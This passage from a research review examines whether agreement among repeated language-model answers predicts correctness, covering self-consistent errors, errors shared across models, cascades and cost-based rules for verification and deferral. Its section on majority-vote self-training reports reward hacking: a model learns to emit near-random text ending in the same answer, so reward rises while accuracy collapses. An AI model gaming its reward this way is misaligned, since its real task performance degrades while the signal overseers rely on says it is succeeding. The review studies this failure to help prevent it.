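Models from different companies often made the same mistakes, so a second company's model may not offer an independent opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4.1 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Ding calculated from how often each model chose each letter that chance would produce about five matches (38%). Claude Haiku 4.5 also had more matches than expected, by a similar margin. For Opus the margin was smaller and could be chance.

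All four models missed the same six questions. The answer key may be wrong for some of these, in which case the models' agreement would be evidence against the key. Ding found at least one GPQA question where models consistently disagreed with the listed answer.

### Sending hard questions to a larger model

To save money, companies let a cheap model answer when its samples agree and send the question to an expensive model when they don't. Ding simulated such a cascade with the recorded samples.

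| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always gpt-4.1 nano | 30% |
| Always gpt-4.1 | 33% |
| Pass questions up at random | at most 34% |
| Pass questions up when agreement is low | at most 36% |
| Always gpt-4.1 mini | 40% |
| Perfect choice of model for each question | 44% |

Ding labels these as GPQA results, but they seem to combine both question sets, since gpt-4.1's 33% is midway between its 48% on GPQA and its 17% on AIME. Using agreement to choose which questions to pass to the expensive model worked slightly better than choosing at random. The cascade still did worse than using the middle model for everything, because it sent the hard questions to a model that was no better at them. This failure reflects the choice of expensive model more than the quality of the signal, and a developer could have found the problem by testing each model alone first.

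Agreement was more useful for determining when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped sampling once the samples agreed used 60% fewer samples on average, with the same error rate.

Most of this evidence comes from coursework. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and the released files don't include the temperature of each run. Ding chose the main comparisons after seeing earlier analyses. The gpt-4.1 models answer without the long hidden reasoning that most current models use, so the exact figures may not apply to those newer models.

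### A better result in scientific question answering

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, reached a much more favourable conclusion, partly on the same questions. They collected 685,000 long responses from 12 open models to science and maths questions, including GPQA, and compared four confidence signals. Only agreement between the final answers of ten samples was well calibrated.

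The two studies count answers differently. Ding's participants had a model choose one of four options. Müller and colleagues showed the model each option separately and asked whether it was correct, so every question produced four yes-or-no judgements. A judgement's score was the share of the other nine samples that agreed with it.

Suppose a model accepts the same single option every time a question is repeated, and that option is right on 52% of the questions. In Ding's scheme, the agreement rate is 1.0 and accuracy is 52%, a gap of 48 points. In the yes-or-no scheme, all four of the model's judgements are correct when it accepts the right option. When it accepts a wrong one, only two are correct, because it has also rejected the right one. Its accuracy is therefore 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.5, or 76%. The agreement rate is still 1.0, so the gap halves to 24 points even though the model's answers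 are the same.

Format can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also did well on problems with free numerical answers. The choice of measure matters too, because one of the study's main summaries is the correlation between a score and the accuracy of the answers at that score. Like a retest correlation, it ignores a constant gap, so scores that are always 30 points too low can still have a correlation of 1. The correlation could therefore be high even with the kind of underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found when models reasoned through maths problems.

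Verbalized confidence failed badly in this study. The chat models nearly always gave one of a few high numbers, with no visible relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially the gpt-oss family on the hardest questions. One of the three models Del and colleagues tested was gpt-oss-20b, so the choice of models may partly explain why verbalized confidence looks so much stronger in their study.

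### Few errors, and some that were not errors

Two more recent models did far better at stating their confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and measured agreement by counting how many of three further answers matched the first.

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
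|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence asked for afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement comes last again, by a wide margin. But these figures come from only 99 questions, of which DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong and Claude Sonnet 5 eight. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three further answers matched the wrong one. At best, those four errors tie with the right answers and the other five rank below them, so the AUROC can't exceed (5 + 4 × 0.5)/9, or 0.778. The actual figure is 0.765. If just one further answer had differed on one of those four errors, the limit would have been 0.833.

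Adding agreement to stated confidence helped one model and hurt the other, and both changes could be due to chance. These results don't contradict those of Del and colleagues, whose models started from AUROCs near 0.7 and had more room to improve.

Grading mattered as much as the choice of signal. A program first compared the answers with an answer key and marked 14 of DeepSeek's as wrong. Meyer and colleagues then read those 14, found that four were right, and dropped one question as disputed. The program had rejected "Hazell" because the key had "James Hazell", and the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. Four of Claude Sonnet 5's 12 apparent errors disappeared in the same way.

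When the answer key marks a correct answer wrong, that answer usually has high confidence and high agreement, so it looks like overconfidence. On an easy test, a few of these cases can make up a large share of the "confident errors". The researchers reread only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the program accepted are still counted as correct.

High agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are harder. DeepSeek Flash got 90 trivia questions right, and its AUROC is so close to the limit that nearly all of those answers must have been unanimous too. About 4% of its unanimous answers were therefore wrong. For gpt-4.1 on GPQA, 48% of the answers with agreement of at least 0.8 were wrong. The models and the number of samples also differ, but a user could not tell from the agreement rate which of the two situations they were in.

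### Newer models

As models improve, tests of agreement have fewer errors to detect. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested several systems that replace DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's answer when repeated or reworded runs disagree with it. Such a system can improve results only on questions the model first got wrong, and in one comparison there were four. Even fixing all four without changing any right answers would not have been statistically significant, which takes at least six changes in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03, compared with 0.06 for five). On 60 school maths problems, none of the systems that checked for disagreement replaced any answers, so the comparison couldn't show whether they worked.

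Sethi recommends estimating how many errors a study will collect before testing whether disagreement predicts error. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, a study needs 2,500 questions to collect 50 errors. Harder questions produce errors at a higher rate, but the results then describe hard questions, where agreement between answers may relate differently to accuracy.

Data on models from late 2026 are scarce. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports how consistently models identified where an AI agent's work had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict in all three passes on 18 of 20 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol on 15, GPT-5.5 on 10 and the older o3 on 5. GPT-6 Luna, released around the same time as Astra, did so on only 10, so newer models aren't always more stable. These figures don't show whether the stable verdicts were more often right.

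*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested somewhat older models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a larger sample. The models judged other models' answers, and the study changed the wording of the material between runs while keeping its meaning, which is a harder test of stability than an identical repeat. The odds of an error were about eight times higher when a judge's verdicts were inconsistent. Yet 1,213 of the 2,014 errors (60%) were in consistent verdicts, because the judges were consistent in the great majority of cases.

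## Wrong answers that repeat every time

Repeated sampling cannot expose an error that appears in every sample. Question 5 in the invented table was one of these self-consistent errors, and no agreement threshold could remove it. Real models also make them often enough to limit how well agreement can identify wrong answers.

### Fifteen samples, one mistake

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for repeated wrong answers to trivia and science questions. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, as judged by mutual entailment.

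They then measured how well several signals separate right answers from each kind of error. The probe in the last row is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict, from a model's internal state, whether its answer is wrong. The ranges cover four models and two question sets.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
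| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC collapses almost entirely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. These errors have an entropy of about zero, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If 90% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.45, because each tie counts as half. Some values exceed 0.5, probably because the entropy came from ten samples and the definition used fifteen. The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those signals to fail. They all get worse, so these errors resemble right answers in more ways than their stability.

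Whether an error counts as self-consistent also depends on the temperature. If a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and a rival answer 0.1 at a temperature of 1, all 15 samples will match about 21% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.99, and all 15 will match about 83% of the time. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent would therefore have varied at a higher temperature.

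Across nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of errors that varied between repeats fell steeply with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The larger models were more accurate, but repeating the question would miss a larger share of their remaining errors. Some of these apparent errors could be due to mistakes in the answer key, which also look like confident errors. Tan and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human judgement, but that doesn't test the key itself.

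Estimates of how common these errors are depend on which errors are counted. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical responses in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on one question set. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted only high-confidence errors, and over 68% of those persisted across ten resamples. Among high-confidence answers, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. The entropy of the model's final layer did better (0.69 and 0.73), but few users of commercial models can see it.

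### Switching reasoning on and off

Tan and colleagues suggested that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training might be the causes, but left the question open. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't settle it, because the two usually also differ in data, size and training. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, an open model family that lets users switch written reasoning on or off without changing the weights. He drew eight samples per problem from the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes.

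His measure, the collision index, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

This index is the matching chance from the pi example, calculated from the wrong answers only. Suppose five of eight samples are wrong, with three answering 5 and the others answering 2 and 8. The index is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. If all five wrong samples had answered 5, it would be 1.

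| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (maths problems) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect, ten rises out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they involve only two models, and several of the individual differences are too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

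Reasoning also makes the models more accurate, so the remaining errors could come from different problems. To check, Althoubi kept only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison had too few such problems to use. The index still rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12.

The experiment shows that reasoning concentrates errors, but it doesn't quite show why. A plausible explanation is that working through the steps removes careless slips, which produce varying answers, and leaves mistaken ideas, which produce the same wrong answer each time. Althoubi interprets the result to mean that the chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before the model writes it down. In the 8B model, a higher probability for the answer's tokens was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off, but of a wrong one with reasoning on.

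The second effect works in the opposite direction. Althoubi uses the term "danger zone" for the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples are right, because voting can seldom go wrong on the others. Across the ten comparisons, the danger zone averaged 36.9% of problems without reasoning and 13.6% with it, a 2.7-fold reduction.

The number of self-consistent errors depends on both how many problems fall in the danger zone and how often those problems end in a unanimous wrong answer. Suppose there are 1,000 problems, and 20% of the danger zone ends in a unanimous wrong answer without reasoning but 40% with it (these two rates are invented). That gives 74 such errors among 369 danger-zone problems without reasoning, and 54 among 136 with it. Reasoning leaves fewer unanimous mistakes, so looking only at the concentration of errors would wrongly suggest that it had made unanimous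 answers less trustworthy. But with reasoning, a mistake that does occur is less likely to show up as disagreement.

Across eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy, whether or not the models reasoned. Agreement was a slightly worse confidence signal with reasoning on. In the 8B model, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other sets. Althoubi tested confidence-weighted voting across 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

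### Most errors pass the filter

Even a signal that tracks errors well can miss most of them. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams. Despite the paper's title, the models answered the questions themselves instead of grading other models' answers. The researchers altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the text or adding irrelevant details. They made three variants of each kind and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

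A filter that accepted consistency scores of at least 0.8 would have passed 90% of the 23,170 cases and cut the error rate among accepted cases from 8.7% to 5.8%. But it would still have passed 60% of the errors, because those wrong answers were consistent.

A stricter threshold hardly changes this. Errors above the threshold made up 5.24% of all cases at 0.8 and still 5.05% when the filter required perfect consistency. In 78% of the errors above 0.8, the models gave an identical wrong answer to every variant. (The two figures are compatible only if the score treats some differently written answers as the same.)

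### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Majority votes are often right, so researchers have tried using them instead of an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded every response that matched the most common answer. At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers. With a set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy on separate tests roughly doubled, peaking after 400 to 600 training steps.

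Accuracy then collapsed just as the model's reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. The reward depends only on whether the model's answers agree with each other, so a model that answers 7 to every question earns the highest possible reward.

Agreement loses its value as a signal even before a model reaches that extreme. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived what this kind of training aims for at each update:

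new odds on the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction. The formula has no term for whether the majority answer is right.

Suppose each training update doubles the odds of the most common answer. On one question that answer is right and starts with a probability of 0.9, and on another it is wrong and starts at 0.4. After ten updates the probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.9985. The right answer still has the higher probability, but the gap is too small to see in a handful of samples. Ten samples would be unanimous 99.9% of the time on the first question and 98.5% on the second. Before training, they would have been unanimous 35% of the time on the first and almost never on the second.

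In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues saw the majority reward keep rising while accuracy fell. Changing the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, cites a run in which the share of correctly assigned rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. In another study it covers, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

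Part of the early success comes from wrong answers being scattered. The same review reports that at the start of one run, only 37% of the most common answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. If the most common answer is wrong but only 3 of 32 responses give it, and the other 29 are wrong in different ways, the training correctly withholds a reward from those 29. That protection disappears as the model's errors concentrate on the same answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a wrong answer wins the vote, earns rewards, becomes more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. It also found that the most common answer was wrong much more often on harder questions.

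Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, for questions with two possible answers, drawing more samples doesn't stop training on the majority answer from reinforcing a wrong majority. Their training method is more cautious when the vote is split, so they say it doesn't correct decisive wrong majorities.

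Training on a model's own output doesn't always go this badly. *TRUER* (2026) audited one run on MATH-500 and found that reward accuracy barely changed, from 94.7% to 94.2%. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own answers for five rounds, without majority voting. The AUROC of its token probabilities hardly changed (0.711 to 0.704). But accuracy fell from 87% to 80% on the fifth of questions with the highest confidence, where a system would be most likely to accept answers without checking.

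Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse in several ways. They stopped training early, using a small set of labelled problems to find when accuracy peaked. They also used fixed majority answers from the original model as targets, so that the model couldn't change its own targets. Fixed targets kept accuracy up, but they still reward agreement on a wrong answer whenever the target is wrong, so I expect them to make agreement less informative too, though the study didn't measure that.

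Training can also aim for useful disagreement between repeated answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* uses a reward for well-calibrated agreement, but shows that this reward alone would favour varied and mostly wrong answers while accuracy is low. The method therefore also rewards correct answers, and gives calibration more weight only later in training. Rewarding correct answers again requires an answer key, which majority voting was meant to avoid.

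### Asking a second model

A different model might catch a model's mistakes if it doesn't share them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

In a cross-model probe, a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe predicts from the second model's internal state whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this prediction and the prediction from the first model's own probe. On self-consistent errors, this method raised the AUROC from an average of 0.81 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they came from different sets.

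Some of the benefit comes from the second model's greater knowledge. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered science questions, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's probe. The method also requires labelled answers for training and access to a model's internal state.

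Other studies find much more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Ding's smaller check also found errors that recurred across providers.

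The 60% and the 9.6% have different denominators. Kim and colleagues looked only at cases where both models were wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from all the first model's self-consistent errors, most of which the second model may have avoided. If the second model was wrong on 16% of those questions and gave the same wrong answer as the first in 60% of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6%. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample, which lowers the count.

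What a user needs to know is how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests on 15 open models, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, the formula gives 9.8% false agreement at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, false agreement falls to 6.3%, so the second model's accuracy matters more here than its family. In the measured results, pairing across families lowered false agreement from 9.8%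 to 8.9% with one kind of probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

A vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

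Comparing models can still miss errors they share. In the finance study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong in 159 of 4,264 cases, when independent errors would have produced about 45. Hard questions raise that number even if the models haven't learned the same falsehoods. Whatever the cause, a user comparing their answers gets no warning if the wrong answers match.

### Rewording and reversing the question

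Rewording a question tests whether the answer depends on the phrasing. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varied the prompts for three question sets and found large differences in how many errors persisted. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, most errors survived the changes. On Med-HALT, a medical set, far more errors appeared with some prompts but not others, as if the models were guessing. Rewording can reveal a guess, but a model that has learned a misconception will usually repeat it when the question is reworded, much as Koriat's students repeated their answers to misleading questions.

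The finance study allows a rough comparison between paraphrasing a question and repeating it. Consistent errors made up 5.3% of GPT-5.5's cases when the question was paraphrased and 4.9% when it was repeated with different reasoning instructions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 6.4% and 5.0%. Paraphrasing therefore left at least as many errors undetected as repetition did.

Asking the opposite question is a sharper test than repeating the same one, because the right answer has to change. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the error can be detected without an answer key. When two models each accept both claims, they share an error. In the models' written verdicts, these contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of false agreements, after the researchers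 corrected for a tendency to say yes.

The rest were flips, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A flip contains no contradiction, so a consistency check can't distinguish it from a right answer. A model that gets better at answering opposite questions consistently will make fewer detectable errors, even if it makes just as many flips.

### Changing a number

For calculations, another test is to change a quantity in the question and see whether the model's stated method still predicts its answer. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tried this with Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, on school maths problems. In one, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and 4 to get 41, and doubled that to get $82. The arithmetic is correct at every step, but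 the method is wrong, and the right answer is $18.

Hegde's program turns the written steps into a formula, here 2 × (16 × 3 − 3 − 4), in which each number from the question can vary. It changes one number, calculates the new result, and gives the model the altered question once.

| Question | The formula gives | The model answers | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82 | 82 | 18 |
| Price raised to $5 | 205 | 450 | 45 |
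| Eggs raised to 32 | 178 | 72 | 50 |

In both altered versions the model's answer differs from the formula's, which counts against the original solution. The check never uses the right answers.

The program could apply the check to 847 solutions, of which 31.6% were right. When the model's answer to the altered question matched the formula, 60.6% of the solutions were right. A mismatch was weaker evidence, since it occurred for 83.6% of wrong solutions but also for 45.5% of right ones. The model got only about 29% of the altered questions right, so it often failed the check even when its first solution was right. Hegde therefore treats a match as support for an answer but never rejects an answer because of a mismatch.

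The check misses a wrong method that the model applies again. If Llama 2 had repeated its plan with the price at $5, it would have answered 205 and passed. Of the 579 wrong solutions, 95 (16%) passed this way, as did 22% of those with a wrong plan but correct arithmetic. The check also requires a number that the program can safely change, which ruled out 29% of the problems. It can't be used on a question such as who wrote a particular book.

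Hegde didn't test whether the errors it caught were self-consistent. The results could also change with a stronger model, which would answer more of the altered questions correctly, so fewer sound solutions should fail. But if that model's remaining errors come from stable misunderstandings, as Althoubi's results suggest for reasoning models, it would also be more likely to repeat a wrong plan and pass.

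## When disagreement should trigger deferral or verification

Disagreement between answers should trigger verification or deferral when the harm from the errors this prevents outweighs the extra time and effort. Verification means checking an answer against something other than the model's own repetition of it, and deferral means passing the question to a person or another model.

### The cost of a check and the cost of an error

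Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss if someone relies on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check finds and corrects every error. Relying on the answer has an expected loss of pL, while checking it costs c whatever the outcome, so a check is worthwhile when:

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

For example, if ordering the wrong part costs a garage $200 and a call to the supplier costs $20, the mechanic should call whenever the chance of a wrong part is above 10%.

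Asking again can improve the estimate of p. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. On a fresh-context repeat, its answer changes on 45% of the questions it first got wrong and 10% of those it first got right. These rates are invented. Out of 1,000 questions:

| Second answer | First answer right | First answer wrong | Chance that the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 80 | 90 | 53% |
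| Same | 720 | 110 | 13% |
| All questions | 800 | 200 | 20% |

If an answer changes when the question is repeated, the chance of an error rises from 20% to 53%, but if it stays the same, the chance falls only to 13%. Checking for changed answers misses 110 of the 200 errors (55%) because the model repeats the same wrong answer.

The next table gives the total cost of three policies over the 1,000 questions. The unit is the loss from one error.

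| Policy | A check costs 10% of the loss | A check costs 30% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 200 | 200 |
| Check only changed answers | 127 | 161 |
| Check every answer | 100 | 300 |

When a check costs 10% of the loss from a wrong answer, even unchanged answers are risky enough to check, so repeating the question doesn't help. At 30%, only changed answers are worth checking. Without the repeat, the best policy at 30% would be never to check, so the repeat saves 39 units, or 3.9% of the loss per question, and is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The repeat can't change the decision if a check costs less than 13% of the loss or more than 53%.

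### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks miss some errors and spoil some right answers. Let s be the share of wrong answers that a check corrects and h the share of right answers that it replaces with wrong ones. Checking then prevents an expected loss of psL but adds one of (1 − p)hL, so it is worthwhile when:

p > (c/L + h) / (s + h)

With s = 0.8 and h = 0.05, the threshold rises from 10% to 18% for the cheaper check and from 30% to 41% for the more expensive one. Only 13% of the unchanged answers are wrong, so even the cheaper check is no longer worth running on them. It would correct 88 errors but spoil 36 right answers, a net gain of 52, and would cost as much as 83 errors.

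Deferral follows the same logic. If the person or model that takes over is wrong on a share u of the deferred questions, deferral is worthwhile when p > u + c/L. This error rate has to be measured on the deferred questions, because they are usually harder than average. Ding's cascade did badly because it sent hard questions to a larger model that was no better at them.

Ahuja (2026), in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference*, derives when using a cheap model and passing some questions to an expensive one is better than using the expensive model for everything. Let κ be the cost of a cheap answer divided by the cost of an expensive one, and e the share of questions passed to the expensive model. The pair costs κ + e per question, compared with 1 for the expensive model alone, so it saves money only if e < 1 − κ. The pair's error rate must also stay close enough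 to the expensive model's.

In Ahuja's example, the cheap model is wrong 40% of the time, the expensive model is wrong 5% of the time, and the operator will accept an error rate two percentage points above the expensive model's. With a perfect confidence signal, the system must send 35% of questions to the expensive model, so it saves money if κ is below 0.65. With a useless signal, it must send 94%, and κ must be below 0.06.

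Sampling the cheap model several times multiplies its cost. If an expensive answer costs 30 times as much as a cheap one, the operator can afford fewer than two samples per question when the samples carry no information, and at most 19 when they give a perfect signal. On hardware the operator already owns, where the ratio might be 1,000, the limits are about 57 and 653. Ahuja offers no experiments, and the derivation assumes that the expensive model is as accurate on the questions it receives as on the others. Ahuja says more realistic assumptions would make such systems harder to justify.

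A signal that takes little compute may still miss too many errors. In the invented example, if a model with a 5% error rate took over the 17% of questions whose answers changed, the total error rate would still be 11.9%. Nearly all of that comes from the 110 errors the signal didn't flag.

### Four models and 520 answers

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested disagreement both as a warning and as a trigger for action. They gave four models 130 prompts: 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a constraint, such as listing three colours in a particular data format. Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7. They took the most common answer and measured instability with entropy.

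| Group | Answers | Errors | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 130 | 14 | 0.643 | 0.514–0.768 |
| GPT-4o mini | 130 | 36 | 0.793 | 0.710–0.872 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 | 19 | 0.799 | 0.712–0.879 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 130 | 32 | 0.750 | 0.659–0.836 |
| School maths | 200 | 12 | 0.680 | – |
| Multiple choice | 200 | 59 | 0.656 | – |
| Constraints | 120 | 30 | 0.963 | – |

The models' intervals all overlap, so the study can't show that disagreement works better for one model than for another. GPT-4o's interval almost reaches 0.5 because the model made only 14 errors. The maths result is based on 12 errors, none of them by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

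The high AUROC for constraints is misleading. On those prompts, a program checked whether each response obeyed the instruction, and the researchers calculated entropy from its results. A system with such a program can reject bad responses directly, without measuring disagreement.

All five samples agreed on 421 of the 520 answers, and 40 of these (9.5%) were wrong. Of the 99 answers with any disagreement, 61 (62%) were wrong. Disagreement flagged 60% of the errors and 9% of the correct answers. By the decision rule, a perfect check that costs 30% of the loss from a wrong answer is worthwhile only for the 99 unstable answers. At 10%, it is unclear whether checking the unanimous answers is also worthwhile, because the 95% interval for their error rate runs from about 7% to 13%.

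Arana and colleagues also tested withholding answers when entropy exceeded a threshold. At any threshold up to 0.5, the system answered 81.0% of the prompts with 90.5% accuracy. The results didn't change across this range because there were only five samples per prompt. The smallest possible entropy above zero is 0.50 nats, for a four-to-one split, so every lower threshold accepts only unanimous answers. Arana and colleagues instead interpret the constant results as a sign that the threshold needs no careful tuning. At 0.6, the system answered 94.2% of the prompts, and accuracy fell to 84.2% because it now accepted the 69 four-to-one splits. Only about 46% of those answers were right, so even one differing sample was a strong sign that an answer might be wrong.

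The last experiment tested whether asking the model again, with an instruction to reason step by step, would correct its answers. Accuracy was 80.6% without re-asking. Re-asking only the questions with unstable answers raised it to 92.3%, and re-asking all of them raised it to 100%. Re-asking the same number of randomly chosen questions gained little, because 99 random answers would be expected to include only about 19 of the 101 errors.

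An accuracy of 92.3% means 480 of 520 answers were right, which leaves 40 errors, the same as the number of unanimous errors. Targeted repair must therefore have fixed all 61 unstable errors without spoiling any right answers. That is surprisingly good, as is 100% for universal repair, given that GPT-4o mini started at 60% on the multiple-choice questions. Counting every repaired answer as right would produce the same figures, so they are best treated as an upper limit.

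Targeted repair used 22.5% fewer tokens than universal repair (737,865 against 951,624). The saving is modest because most of the tokens went on the five samples. If every repair took about the same number of tokens, a single step-by-step answer to each prompt would have needed only about 264,000. On these results, asking for reasoning the first time would have used fewer tokens and been more accurate than measuring disagreement. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of choosing which answers to repair, and they leave that test to future work.

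### Signals that failed on hard science questions

Disagreement was much less useful on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that Ding also used. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave all 198 questions to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and drew 64 samples per question. Majority voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions. Llama's average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but its chance of being right fell on 65.7% of the questions. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on many others.

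A gate that identified the questions where voting helps could in principle add at least 10 points to single-answer accuracy. Bahuguna tried an agreement gate that drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it, and otherwise voted over all 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting, but used about a third fewer samples.

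| Agreement rate over all samples | Qwen: questions | Qwen: right | Llama: questions | Llama: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 56 | 33.9% | 79 | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 83 | 27.7% | 84 | 33.3% |
| 0.75 or higher | 59 | 52.5% | 35 | 28.6% |

Qwen's high-agreement answers, those with an agreement rate of at least 0.75, were right far more often than the rest. But almost half of them were wrong, so a perfect check would be worthwhile on every answer if it costs less than 47% of the loss from a wrong answer. Llama's agreement rate showed no visible sign of predicting correctness. Its high-agreement answers were less accurate than the others, but there were only 35 of them, so the difference could easily be chance. Llama's single answers were also hardly better than random guesses among four options.

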